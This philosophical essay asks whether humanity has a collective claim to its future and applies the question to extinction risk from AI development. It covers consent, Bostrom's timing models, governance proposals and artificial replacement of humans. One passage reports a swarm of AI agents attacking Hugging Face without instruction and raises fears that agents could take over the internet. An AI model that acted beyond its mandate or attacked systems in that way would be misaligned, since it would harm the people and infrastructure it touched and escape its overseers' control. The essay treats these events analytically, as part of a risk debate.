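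Another objection is that progress may be pointless if it doesn't make anyone better off. Knutzen imagines people all over the Earth holding up lights in a pattern that would look beautiful from space. Nobody will ever see it, and holding the lights does the participants no good. He agrees that they would have no reason to do this. But he thinks science is different because it aims at something valuable and gives meaning to the lives of people who take part. He would still hope for people to find a unified theory of physical forces, even if it made nobody happier.

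Many people who are curious about the universe would agree. But it helps Knutzen's case that we can easily imagine people caring about the theory. The people who take Glover's drug may not care what anyone discovers after them, and if future people didn't care either, completing science would start to look like holding up the lights.

### Projects that end and projects that don't

Knutzen accepts that the reason he describes might not always apply. If humanity finished its projects, or had never started any, extinction would not be bad in this way. In Parfit's case, where everyone lives for a thousand years and has no children, this last generation might have time to complete science. On Knutzen's account, they would then leave no scientific work unfinished, though there might be other reasons to regret that nobody came after them.

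Masny thinks the reason is harder to exhaust. He draws an analogy with Susan Wolf's view that an individual's life gets its meaning from active engagement in worthwhile projects. Someone who has lived passively has a reason to start doing something worthwhile. If humanity is similar, it would have a reason to continue even if it had never begun a worthwhile project, as long as it was likely to begin one. It could also keep finding meaning in art and in treating people decently, which are never finished.

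Masny also denies that humanity has to last a long time for its history to be meaningful. Suppose billions of people complete science in fifty years, or the same number complete it over 5,000 years with the same total effort. He thinks these histories are equally meaningful, other things being equal. In practice science takes a long time, but that makes a long future useful rather than good in itself.

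The analogy has a gap. A woman who wastes her life makes her own life worse, and Wolf thinks wanting some meaning is part of enlightened self-interest. But if humanity has no welfare, a meaningless history isn't worse for humanity. It may still be worse than a meaningful one, though collective meaning is then another value owed to no one, like the final value Frick attributes to humanity.

### What "potential" measures

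Ord's term "potential" covers science, art, justice and many things that nobody has thought of yet. These can't all happen: humanity might keep thousands of languages alive or come to speak only one, and it might settle other planets or leave them alone. Many people could share the benefits of any one of these futures, but nobody could share in all of them. So if humanity's potential is a single good, we need some way to measure it.

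Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers several ways to define potential. It might be the value of the best future still possible, or the expected value of the future, which is the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability. Tonn's concern with keeping options open suggests another measure, the range of good futures still possible, which Greaves doesn't consider.

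An example shows how these can come apart. Suppose there is an even chance that the future will be either a disaster worth 0 or a good future. There are ten possible good futures, all equally likely. One is worth 100 and each of the other nine is worth 60. Now compare two events:

- A global dictatorship takes over, with a 99% chance of lasting until humanity dies out. If it lasts, the future is worth 0. If people overthrow it, the ten good futures are open again and equally likely.
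- Governments agree to a permanent treaty that guarantees one of the futures worth 60 and rules out all the others.

| Situation | Best future still possible | Expected value | Good futures still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either event | 100 | 32 | 10 |
| After the dictatorship takes over | 100 | 0.64 | 10 |
| After the treaty | 60 | 60 | 1 |

The treaty closes nine options out of ten and makes the best possible future 40% less valuable, yet it nearly doubles the expected value. The people who signed it therefore destroyed most of humanity's potential if "potential" means the number of options, moderately reduced it if it means the value of the best possible future, and greatly increased it if it means expected value.

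The dictatorship is based on one of Greaves's own examples. She thinks it is clearly an existential catastrophe, even though the small chance of escape leaves the best possible future as good as before. She also points out that almost nothing becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity down to the last atom.

Greaves also considers defining humanity's potential as how well we would expect things to go if humanity acted as well as it could. But dictators who acted as well as they could would presumably give up power, so on this definition their takeover might hardly reduce humanity's potential. Such a takeover is frightening because we don't expect people to act that well. Greaves concludes that expected value is the best way to understand potential, and that defining existential catastrophe directly in terms of expected value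 would be less confusing.

This is a sensible way to compare risks, but expected value is an odd thing to have a claim to, because it changes with our evidence. Greaves describes people who live under a dictatorship and hope to overthrow it, not knowing that its technology has made it permanent. If they discover the truth, they will expect a much worse future, but the discovery takes nothing away from them. Greaves avoids this problem by asking what an event causes, rather than what it is evidence of. Anyone who thinks humanity has a claim to its potential should do the same. Otherwise, their view would imply that a journalist who exposed the regime's secret wronged humanity.

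Even then, expected value needn't be a collective good, because it might consist entirely of the happiness of later individuals. It would then be more like the sea wall than the sisters' language. A range of options seems more like something one generation holds for the next, but no generation can keep every option open. It can't, for example, leave its successors both a city on Mars and an untouched planet there. A particular shared project, such as science, is therefore a more coherent collective good than humanity's potential as a whole.

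### How much austerity

Suppose the risk of extinction would fall by one in a thousand if everyone now alive spent the rest of their lives in bare subsistence. If Carl Sagan was right that 500 trillion people might live in the future, this would save 500 billion lives on average. Even if austerity were as bad as losing all eight billion present lives, the expected gain would be more than sixty times as large as the loss. Anyone who simply adds up expected welfare should apparently favour austerity.

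Each later generation could do the same calculation for as long as there were similar risks to reduce. Humanity might survive for thousands of years while each generation gave up a good life for the sake of later people, who would do the same.

A shared project is less demanding. A long period of austerity would interrupt the science it was supposed to protect, because people who barely have enough to eat can't build particle accelerators. If Masny is right that finishing in 5,000 years is as good as finishing in fifty, there is also no reason for anyone to suffer to finish sooner. Knutzen claims only that progress has some weight of its own, and allows that welfare might almost always outweigh it, so he would struggle to justify asking people to go hungry for it, though he can ask them to pay for telescopes.

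### Pressure to have children

Humanity can't continue unless people have children, but it doesn't need any particular person to have one. A population replaces itself if women have about 2.1 children on average, so some can have four and others none. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, argues that people are morally free to have an additional child or not, and that the world is no worse if they don't, other things being equal. Someone could accept this and still think it would be terrible if everybody stopped having children.

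Governments can respond to low birth rates by paying for childcare or giving parents time off work. These measures cost taxpayers money but don't force anyone to become a parent. In 1966 Nicolae Ceaușescu's government in Romania instead banned most abortions to increase the population. Births nearly doubled the next year. Thousands of women died from illegal abortions before the ban ended in December 1989. Ceaușescu reportedly called the foetus the property of the whole society, a crude way of saying that the community has a claim to people's children.

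It is harder to say what people should do when there are few of them. Suppose twenty people survive a catastrophe and humanity will end unless every woman among them has several children, but one woman doesn't want any. Her decision may determine whether there is any more science or music. The others can reasonably plead with her, but most people would still think it monstrous to force her.

### Ten miserable generations

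The claims of people who don't yet exist can also conflict with humanity's survival. Suppose a war leaves a million survivors on poisoned land. If they have children, the next ten generations, of a million people each, will have lives so painful that they are not worth living. The land will recover after 250 years, and another thousand generations of a million people each will live well. If each bad life is worth −10 and each good one +10, the bad lives total −100 million and the good ones +10 billion.

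Bennett's view gives the opposite answer from the sum. He thought that creating a miserable person is wrong because an actual person will then suffer. He didn't think that the happiness of merely possible people gives us a reason to create them, so the thousand good generations can't make up for the ten bad ones. Fanciullo notes that Frick lets bad lives defeat the reason to preserve humanity even when only our nearer descendants would have them. Frick must therefore believe that humanity's final value doesn't justify every sacrifice, even if humanity would later flourish for 25,000 years.

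The survivors also can't carry out the plan by themselves. They can have miserable children, but each of the next nine generations, having been wronged itself, would have to wrong its own children in the same way. If the fourth generation refused, four million people would have suffered for nothing.

The case is different if the ten generations' lives would be hard but worth living. Through much of history, perhaps half of all children died before growing up, yet few people now wish their ancestors had stopped having children. If the survivors expected lives like those, they could have children without giving them grounds to complain about having been born.

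### Whether a collective claim licenses sacrifice

These conflicts suggest a serious objection to giving humanity a claim of its own. Rulers have often sacrificed people for the supposed good of a nation or a revolution, and humanity is larger than any nation. Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a creature that gets so much more out of everything than people do that utilitarians would have to sacrifice everyone to it. Humanity looks like such a creature if it stands to lose trillions of good lives and all later science.

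Scanlon's refusal to add up different people's complaints wouldn't protect individuals here, because humanity would be a single claimant. The woman who doesn't want children would lose to it, and so would each person in the ten generations of misery. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, finds moral problems with various measures meant to prevent extinction or to create positive value in the future, even without supposing that humanity has a claim. He contrasts these measures with low-risk ways of reducing personal disasters such as illness.

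A defender of humanity's claim can reply that a real claim can be overridden. If you have promised to meet a friend for lunch but stop to help someone who has been hit by a car, your friend's claim is overridden. She still had one, which is why you owe her an explanation. Likewise, humanity could have a claim to continue existing, even if a person's claim not to bear children or not to be born into misery overrides it.

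But if the size of the loss were all that mattered, humanity's claim would hardly ever give way. The reply must therefore explain why some individuals' claims defeat even an enormous loss, and Judith Jarvis Thomson's "A Defense of Abortion" (1971) suggests a reason. In her example, you wake up connected to a violinist who will die unless he uses your kidneys for nine months. She argued that his right to life doesn't give him a right to use your body, and that you may disconnect yourself. The size of his loss doesn't determine what he is entitled to. In the same way, humanity might have a claim that nobody destroy it without having a claim to the use of anyone's womb.

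This protects individuals, but it makes it harder to say that Glover's last generation wrongs humanity. They only decline to do what would keep humanity going, without killing anyone or destroying any institutions, and they could compare themselves to someone who disconnects from the violinist. Thomson thought that if the violinist needed your kidneys for just one hour, refusing would be indecent but wouldn't violate his rights. People who would have been glad to have children before the drug changed their minds may likewise be acting badly without depriving humanity of anything it was owed.

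The claim would have more force against someone who endangers humanity than against someone who declines to sustain it. A company that risked everyone's future to make its product cheaper couldn't use the same defense as a woman who doesn't want children, because forgoing a profit doesn't require anyone to give up the use of their body or bring a miserable child into the world. Humanity's claim could therefore outweigh the company's interest even if it didn't outweigh hers.

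## From claims to limits on AI development

Companies are building AI systems that some of their own researchers think could kill everyone. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, researchers at Anthropic, one of the leading developers, warned in September 2026 that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". If humanity has a claim that nobody destroy its future, it may have a complaint against these companies. The argument could go like this:

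1. Humanity has a claim that nobody destroy its future.
2. Some AI development puts that future at serious risk.
3. Anyone who imposes such a risk without authority infringes the claim.
4. The benefits of that development don't justify infringing the claim.
5. So that development is impermissible unless its developers make it safe or someone with authority permits it.

Infringing a claim means doing what it forbids, even with good reason. The argument includes the fourth premise because an infringement can be justified.

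The first premise is in doubt because the human community seems to lack both the agency and the welfare that most theories of claims require. But a similar argument could start from the premise that each person alive has a claim not to be killed. Comparing the two helps show what humanity's claim would add.

### How serious the risk is

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. A serious risk of any of these would satisfy the second premise. They argue that evidence of severe harm isn't yet evidence of any of the three. People live all over the world in very different conditions, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why nobody would stop the process, survive it or rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate a probability.

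In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in ten. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median answer was a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström judged that the risk was well into double-digit percentages.

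These figures are personal judgments and could be badly wrong. But people normally call much smaller risks serious. American regulators want a nuclear reactor's chance of a core meltdown to be below one in 10,000 a year, even though a meltdown would kill at most a small fraction of humanity.

AI developers themselves now describe the danger in strong terms. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, discusses the attack in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published that September. Amodei (2026) fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. That would be a disaster, but it would fall far short of ending humanity, which would take several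 more steps.

Amodei is more hopeful about what careful developers can achieve. Zvi, who writes a newsletter about AI, quotes him in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as saying that nobody can reduce the risks to zero but that "with the right choices, we can make them very small." Zvi complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Even if Amodei is right, the second premise could still be true, because it is about only some AI development. His optimism depends on developers making the right choices, and he thinks they have been moving too fast to do so reliably.

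### Imposing a risk on everyone

Häggström imagines sitting in a taxi with two close relatives when a drawbridge begins to lift. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would say no. Unlike the driver, the head of an AI company asks few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking.

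The third premise therefore seems right about large risks, but it can't be right about all of them. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that people who drive to work or go out with the flu also raise other people's risk of dying. He thinks it would be hypocritical to accept these risks but oppose advanced AI on principle for endangering others. But a ten-mile drive in the United States has only about a one in eight million chance of killing someone. Most of the people a driver endangers also benefit from being allowed to drive, and voters can change the rules of the road. A company that imposed a 5% risk of death on everyone in the world would be doing something very different.

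So there must be some level of risk below which nobody infringes a claim. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 deaths on average. He takes this figure seriously but hesitates to forbid something solely on the basis of multiplying a very small probability by a very large loss. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction a person would accept from AI, and his own is 2%.

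Häggström warns against applying a limit like this to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them. A limit has to cover everything all the companies do over many years, so someone has to decide how much of the permitted risk each company may use.

A risk may infringe a claim even if the harm never happens. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them investigated and found this very unlikely, but they recommended further work. The test went ahead, and we now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire. Like Kumar's speeding driver, who hits nobody, the people in charge may still have wronged those they appeared to be endangering, because the evidence they had at the time had not ruled out the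 end of life on Earth.

### When humanity's claim makes a difference

Suppose a company imposes a 10% risk of death on everyone without asking. Each person can object on her own behalf, and her objection is strong even on Scanlon's theory. Humanity's claim would only be a further reason not to do something that is already clearly wrong.

Humanity's claim could matter more if AI replaced people peacefully, or if building AI were a good bet for each individual. To illustrate the second possibility with invented figures, suppose that people have an average of 40 years left to live. If AI development succeeds, it will cure ageing and most diseases, and they will have 400 years. If it fails, everyone will die immediately. When the risk of failure is *p*, building AI gives people (1 − *p*) × 400 years on average. This equals 40 years when *p* is 90%, so people can expect to live longer with AI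 development at any lower risk of extinction. At a risk of 50%, they can expect 200 years, although there is an even chance that human history will end at once.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) gives a more careful version of this reasoning about superintelligence, or AI that far exceeds human abilities. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who might die in an operation but will die soon without one. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths. If everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live for about 1,400 years. In his simplest model, launching superintelligence immediately would therefore raise life expectancy as long as the risk of it killing everyone was below about 97%.

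Bostrom's 97% figure is a break-even point, not a level of risk he recommends accepting, and it changes a great deal if people care less about years in the distant future. In the 400-year example, the break-even point falls from 90% to about 41% if people discount future years at 3% a year and their annual chance of dying stays constant. Few people would stake their lives on a coin toss that might double the years they have left, and Bostrom's later models also allow for this kind of caution.

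The models also account for safety research, which can make waiting worthwhile. In these models, the best course is often to move fast until superintelligence is nearly ready, then pause for some months or a few years to test it. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," but he says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

People also differ in how much risk is worth taking, and an average doesn't show this. If success gives everyone 400 more years, someone with 5 years left breaks even at a risk of almost 99%, and someone with 65 years left at about 84%. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to hurry than the young and comfortable. A gamble that improves average life expectancy may therefore be a bad bet for many of the people who have to take it.

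Now compare two gambles:

- There is a 90% chance that everyone will die and a 10% chance that everyone will live for 400 years.
- A lottery picks 90% of people at random, who will certainly die, and everyone else will live for 400 years.

Each person has the same prospects in the first gamble and in the lottery, and the two are equal in expected years. The lottery may seem more horrifying because 7.2 billion people are sure to die, but 800 million are sure to survive and carry on human history. If the first gamble is worse in even one respect, individuals' prospects cannot explain why, but either humanity's claim to a future or its final value could.

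### Replies to Bostrom

Häggström, appalled by Bostrom's paper, objects in *Full speed ahead!* that it considers only people alive now, and only how long and how well they live. Many people also care about what happens after their deaths. He doubts that many of them would accept even a 1% risk of everyone dying in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He adds that Bostrom never mentions consent. In Häggström's view, someone who offered people radical life extension with a 95% chance of killing them all, on the grounds that they didn't understand their own interests, would be a paternalist of the worst kind.

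Bostrom had already said that he was leaving future generations out. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he explained that he had also planned to analyse how to minimise existential risk, but had set this aside for future work that might never get done. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, he told critics that he wouldn't defend as correct a view that considers only existing people. He said it might be one part of a more plausible view, and he thought it worth finding out what that part implies.

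This is a fair defence of the calculation, but the comparison with surgery has a problem. The patient with heart disease consents to the operation, takes the risk herself and benefits if it succeeds. Like her, nearly all existing people will die within a century if nothing changes. Humanity isn't dying, because new people replace those who die. If humanity is a patient at all, it is a fairly healthy one, and existing people would be putting it through a dangerous operation to extend their own lives.

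If everyone alive understood the 50% gamble and freely accepted it, they would waive their own claims, as the people who take Glover's drug do. Humanity's claim would then be the main complaint left that anyone could make on behalf of an existing victim, rather than just an extra reason.

### Trade-offs and limits

Humanity's future might instead be something valuable that people should promote. If so, they should choose whatever gives it the best chance, which means weighing the danger of AI against the danger of waiting. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder 2021) models this choice. Each year without superintelligence carries some risk of extinction from other causes, such as a pandemic or nuclear war, that superintelligence might have helped prevent. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as safety research during that year raises the chance of a successful launch enough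 to outweigh this risk.

Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who care about their own survival should accept greater risks.

To illustrate the difference, suppose that launching superintelligence today would carry a 50% risk of extinction, and that safety research reduces this risk by a tenth each year. The table compares four policies. The first comes from Bostrom's simplest timing model, in which people have 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. The next two follow Binder's rule, and the last sets a fixed limit on the risk anyone may impose.

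| Policy | Years to wait | Risk of extinction at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the expected years of people alive now | 9 | 19% |
| Maximise humanity's chance of surviving, if other dangers carry a 0.1% risk each year | 38 | 0.9% |
| Maximise humanity's chance of surviving, if other dangers carry a 0.5% risk each year | 23 | 4.5% |
| Never impose a risk above one in 10,000 | 81 | 0.01% |

Under Binder's rule, the acceptable risk from AI rises as the world becomes more dangerous in other ways. A fixed limit stays the same as other dangers grow, which is roughly what we should expect if humanity has a claim against existential risk. Similarly, living near a volcano doesn't make it acceptable for your neighbour to expose you to a dangerous chemical.

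But the limit can leave humanity worse off. If other dangers carry a 0.5% risk each year, humanity has about a one in three chance of ending during the 81 years of waiting, so its overall chance of surviving is about 67% under the fixed limit, compared with 85% under Binder's rule. It seems odd to protect humanity's claim by making humanity's destruction more likely, even though respecting a constraint sometimes has worse results.

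The same conflict arises for a company that thinks it is safer than its rivals. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% if the company stays out of the race and 8% if it joins, and that 3 of those 8 percentage points would come from its own systems. The company should join if humanity's survival is only a value, but if humanity has a claim, the company has to justify imposing a 3% risk itself. It's not enough to say that someone else would have imposed a larger one.

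Perhaps an AI company could say that humanity would agree. When a patient is unconscious, doctors may presume that she consents to the operation that gives her the best chance of living. Nobody can ask humanity either, so someone who respects its claim might also presume that it consents to whatever makes it safest. A claim would then support much the same policy as a value. However, we trust doctors to presume consent partly because they don't gain much from operating, whereas an AI company may stand to make a fortune.

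A company can also easily be wrong in estimating that joining lowers the risk. Amodei hopes Anthropic will encourage a "race to the top" in which companies compete to be safe. Zvi thinks this also encourages others to race to superintelligence. If he is right, a company that expects to reduce the risk from 10% to 8% might instead raise it.

### What delay could cost

Another objection to the fourth premise is that delay can also deprive humanity of possibilities. Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that if people could one day settle much of the surrounding universe, each year of delay wastes resources that could have supported an enormous number of good lives.

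Bostrom's conclusion in 2003 was nevertheless that people who want to maximise future well-being should worry much more about safety than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity has a billion good years ahead of it, a delay of 10 million years would waste 1% of them, and the loss is about as bad as a 1% chance of losing them all. Ten years is a far smaller part of a billion, so a ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by just a millionth of a percentage point. (This assumes that the delay does nothing else, such as exposing humanity to other dangers.)

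Existing people have much more to lose from a delay. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people will die in the next ten years, and superintelligence might save many of them. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. People dying now have a strong interest in new treatments, and they could reasonably complain if a government banned a safe cure. But they aren't entitled to a cure with a substantial risk of killing everybody else, just as Thomson's violinist isn't entitled to use someone else's kidneys.

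A more serious worry for anyone who cares about humanity's potential is that a pause could become a permanent ban, as Bostrom points out. Governments might build a surveillance system to enforce it, which could lead to a global tyranny. Or research might continue in secret, or in the countries least willing to cooperate. If researchers kept improving computer chips and algorithms during the pause, AI might advance explosively afterwards and be more dangerous than if it had developed steadily.

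These dangers count more against some kinds of delay than others. Bostrom thinks it is relatively safe for a company that is ahead to use some of its lead for precautions, because the pause ends when a competitor catches up. An international prohibition could last much longer and prevent more reckless development, but it would be harder to end. If it reduced the risk of extinction from 10% to 1% but had a 20% chance of permanently destroying most of humanity's potential, it would be hard to justify even for humanity's sake.

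### Who could give permission

The argument's conclusion allows dangerous development if someone with authority permits it. In medicine, the patient has this authority. But Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's point that letting everyone affected by a large project veto it would prohibit such projects altogether. If individuals can't refuse, though, Hansson doesn't think we should call the arrangement informed consent.

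Häggström would settle for democratic consent. He wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, and in his reply to Bostrom he asks that a solid majority of the world's population agree. This would be a great improvement on a few executives deciding for everyone. But if 60% agreed, 3.2 billion people would still face a risk they hadn't accepted. About two billion people are under 15, too young to vote, and they have the longest to live if nothing goes wrong.

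National governments could impose some limits on AI development. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Amodei proposed in June 2026 letting governments block or reverse the release of powerful models if independent testers find unacceptable risks. In a democracy, voters can remove a government that uses this power badly. But the United States has about 4% of the world's population, so its government can hardly accept a risk of extinction on behalf of the rest.

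Governments also disagree about whether to slow down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Donald Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* treated the proposal as an attempt to hold China back. Both responses are about what one country might gain or lose, and neither government was representing humanity.

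Even a unanimous vote by everyone alive might not be enough to permit AI development that puts humanity's existence at risk. People alive now can waive their own claims, but if humanity outlasts them, it isn't clear that they can waive humanity's claim. They may be like trustees managing a fund for a child. A trustee can take sensible risks with the money for the child's benefit without asking her, but he may not bet the whole fund on something that would mainly benefit himself, even if all the other trustees agree.

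By this standard, the living could accept some risk from AI if refusing it would expose humanity to greater dangers. They could not accept a 19% risk of ending humanity merely because doing so would maximise their own life expectancy. This gives humanity's claim a definite role, though someone who thinks humanity has value but no claims could adopt the same rule by treating people as its custodians.

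### How people in the debate speak of humanity

OpenAI's 2018 charter uses the language of trusteeship when it states, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a lawyer, must put someone else's interests before her own. A fiduciary duty is always owed to someone, so taken literally the sentence gives humanity a claim. But the charter also gives OpenAI's mission as ensuring that advanced AI benefits "all of humanity", where "humanity" seems to mean everyone.

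Either way, the duty lacks some of the protections that usually come with it. The beneficiary of a trust can take a dishonest trustee to court, and a client can dismiss her lawyer. Humanity can do neither, and it didn't appoint OpenAI. The charter did include a promise to stop competing with another project that was safety-conscious and close to success, and to help it instead. A loyal fiduciary might do the same, since it shouldn't matter to her who serves the beneficiary best.

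In October 2025, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The statement mentioned possible extinction, but also people losing their jobs, freedom, dignity and control. Individuals can complain about most of these harms.

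The statement requires both safety and public support, whereas the conclusion of the numbered argument requires only one of them. The stricter condition makes sense because proof that superintelligence wouldn't kill anyone wouldn't show that people want to live in the society it would create. Public support also wouldn't be enough to make a dangerous project acceptable if the public can't waive humanity's claim.

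"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from July 2026, is more cautious. Its 1,224 signatories, by Zvi's count in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, all work at leading AI companies. They wrote that AI could help create "a dramatically better future", but that this isn't guaranteed (Communicate Online, *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). They also wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them (Fortune, 2026). As Zvi notes, they did not ask anyone to slow down now.

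The request for the option of a slowdown doesn't depend on any particular view of who has claims. Someone who cares only about existing people could want that option, and so could someone who thinks the future is owed to humanity. The request also responds to a practical problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which any company that slowed down alone would be at a competitive disadvantage. A company may not be able to make the whole industry safe, but it can help create the means to do so and decide what it builds itself.

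Amodei's September essay appeals both to individuals and to humanity. He uses his father's death and his own recovery from cancer to illustrate AI's benefits, but he also writes that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits". Depriving someone of a benefit isn't always a wrong. For example, you don't wrong your neighbour by not giving him your car. If humanity's only claim is that nobody destroy its future, humanity has a complaint against reckless development but not against a reasonable delay.

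Amodei proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies coordinate, and that governments then seek a global agreement. He also says that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", but he doesn't require development to wait until society has decided. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that in a second essay in November 2026, he suggested a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies use a powerful new model to develop its successors. He still considered a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, by contrast, have proposed a law banning AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

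Amodei favours a trade-off, slowing AI development enough to reduce the danger without losing the benefits or letting authoritarian states get ahead, whereas Casar and Sanders want a limit. Amodei does recognise one limit, writing that if Anthropic ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop". But that leaves Anthropic to judge when its own work has become too dangerous, and a trustee with a large personal stake in a gamble would not normally be allowed to decide whether the risk was acceptable.

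## AI futures in which humanity is replaced or loses control

AI could end human history without anyone dying early. People might hand the Earth over to machines that live better than they do, or they might live on comfortably under governments and companies that no longer need them. Living people may welcome either future, and then most of the moral claims against a reckless AI company would not apply. These cases are therefore a harder test of the view that building AI could wrong humanity itself.

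### Making way for something better

Derek Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that humans should arrange their own extinction once they can create artificial beings with much better lives. He assumes that people will be able to build minds that resemble human minds in every way that matters morally, including consciousness and the capacity for love. He also assumes that it will be comparatively easy to leave out human faults such as cruelty, and the decline that comes with age. His argument is roughly this:

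1. It is wrong to benefit ourselves at a far greater cost to future generations, even if our choice changes who will exist.
2. There is no good way to distinguish lowering the welfare of future generations from failing to raise it.
3. So we should greatly improve the welfare of future generations when we can do so at a comparatively low cost to ourselves.
4. Artificial beings could live much better lives than humans do, and make better use of the same resources.
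5. Humanity could die out gradually and in relative comfort.
6. So we should let humanity die out and leave our resources to artificial beings.

The non-identity problem helps defend the second premise against the objection that using up the fuel people will need in 2300 looks worse than failing to put money aside for them. Neither choice need make anyone in 2300 worse off, so Shiller infers that a duty not to lower future welfare can only be a duty not to choose the lower overall level, which is the same as a duty to choose the higher one. He adds that almost every large policy does some harm in the far future, so hardly anything would be permitted if benefits didn't also count.

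Someone who cares about complaints can accept the first premise and still reject the third. If Kumar is right that we owe duties to whoever comes along, the people who run out of fuel in 2300 can complain that we disregarded them, because they will exist, but artificial beings who are never created can't.

Shiller doesn't want to force anyone to die or to give up having children. Each generation could be smaller than the last, and the final humans would have artificial offspring to keep them company. He calls replacing ourselves "the good and decent thing" but doesn't claim that anyone has a duty to do it. His proposal might also give the living some of what they want from successors. A composer, for example, might not mind if artificial musicians play her symphony in 2200. Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that human-like artificial beings could provide the collective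 afterlife that Scheffler described, and so make present lives more meaningful.

Shiller replies to three objections:

- Imperfections can make a life better. He answers that we could build the right ones into artificial beings, including gambling problems if those turned out to help.
- Medicine could improve humans instead. He thinks it will be easier to start from scratch than to repair bodies that nobody designed, and human bodies would still need a great deal of farmland.
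- Humans add to the diversity of the world. He thinks artificial beings could differ from one another much more than humans do, and that a token number of humans could live on in small communities anyway.

This last concession is more important than Shiller suggests. Frick thinks valuing humanity means wanting it to last, which doesn't require a large population. Torres mentions estimates that our species needs between 150 and 40,000 people to have enough genetic diversity to persist. Iceland sustains a literature, a parliament and several orchestras with about 390,000 people, less than a 20,000th of the world's population. If humanity could continue on that scale, artificial beings would gain almost nothing from its extinction. Even someone who accepts all of Shiller's premises therefore has little reason to want the last humans to die out.

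### Loyalty to one's own kind

Shiller suspects that resistance to his conclusion comes from attachment to our own species, which he compares to biases in favour of one's own sex or race. Bernard Williams, from whom Finneron-Burns takes the idea that humanity can matter to us without mattering to the universe, rejected that comparison in "The Human Prejudice". Grau (2016) explains in *A Sensible Speciesism?* that Williams thought philosophers who base moral status on rationality or sentience have to say why those properties count. On his view, if they count because we care about them, being human can count for the same reason, since we care about that too.

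Williams imagined aliens, wiser and better than us, who conclude that removing us would improve the universe. He thought people who give no weight to being human would struggle to explain why they shouldn't help the aliens. Others could resist out of "loyalty to, or identity with, one's species", much as members of a small culture may resist a larger one that wants to absorb them. Shiller's artificial beings are like these aliens, except that we would have built them.

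The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objects that a racist could also treat race as a basic reason and offer no justification. Grau answers that Williams was describing how people think. Racists usually offer false justifications, such as supposed differences in intelligence, whereas most people treat "it's a human being" as a reason that needs no support. But a racist who stopped offering justifications wouldn't have a better view, so this difference can't be what makes loyalty to humanity acceptable.

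A better defence of loyalty to humanity is that it only has to justify declining to be replaced. A small country can decline to merge with a richer neighbour without thinking that its citizens are superior or that it may mistreat foreigners, and humans could likewise decline to be replaced. But this kind of loyalty gives a reason only to people who feel it, and people who wanted to make way for machines would no longer feel it. Loyalty also doesn't imply that its object has any claims. You can be loyal to a language by speaking it to your children, but you don't wrong the language if you stop.

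### Descendants, strangers and uploads

If artificial successors count as part of humanity, as Bostrom's and Ord's definitions allow, then being replaced by them would not end humanity. Torres points out that on Bostrom's definition, humanity would survive even if a superintelligence killed every human being and took over the planet. Two people may therefore agree that we should avoid human extinction while one of them is trying to create the beings that the other fears.

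If humanity is a community in which each generation learns from the one before, then whether artificial successors would continue it depends on how they come to exist. Suppose artificial children grow up in human families, learn Portuguese from their parents and argue with them about politics. It seems that humanity could continue through them, as a family can through adopted children. Suppose instead that engineers design beings who have no interest in human history and who move into the cities after the humans are gone. These beings would seem to replace humanity rather than continue it.

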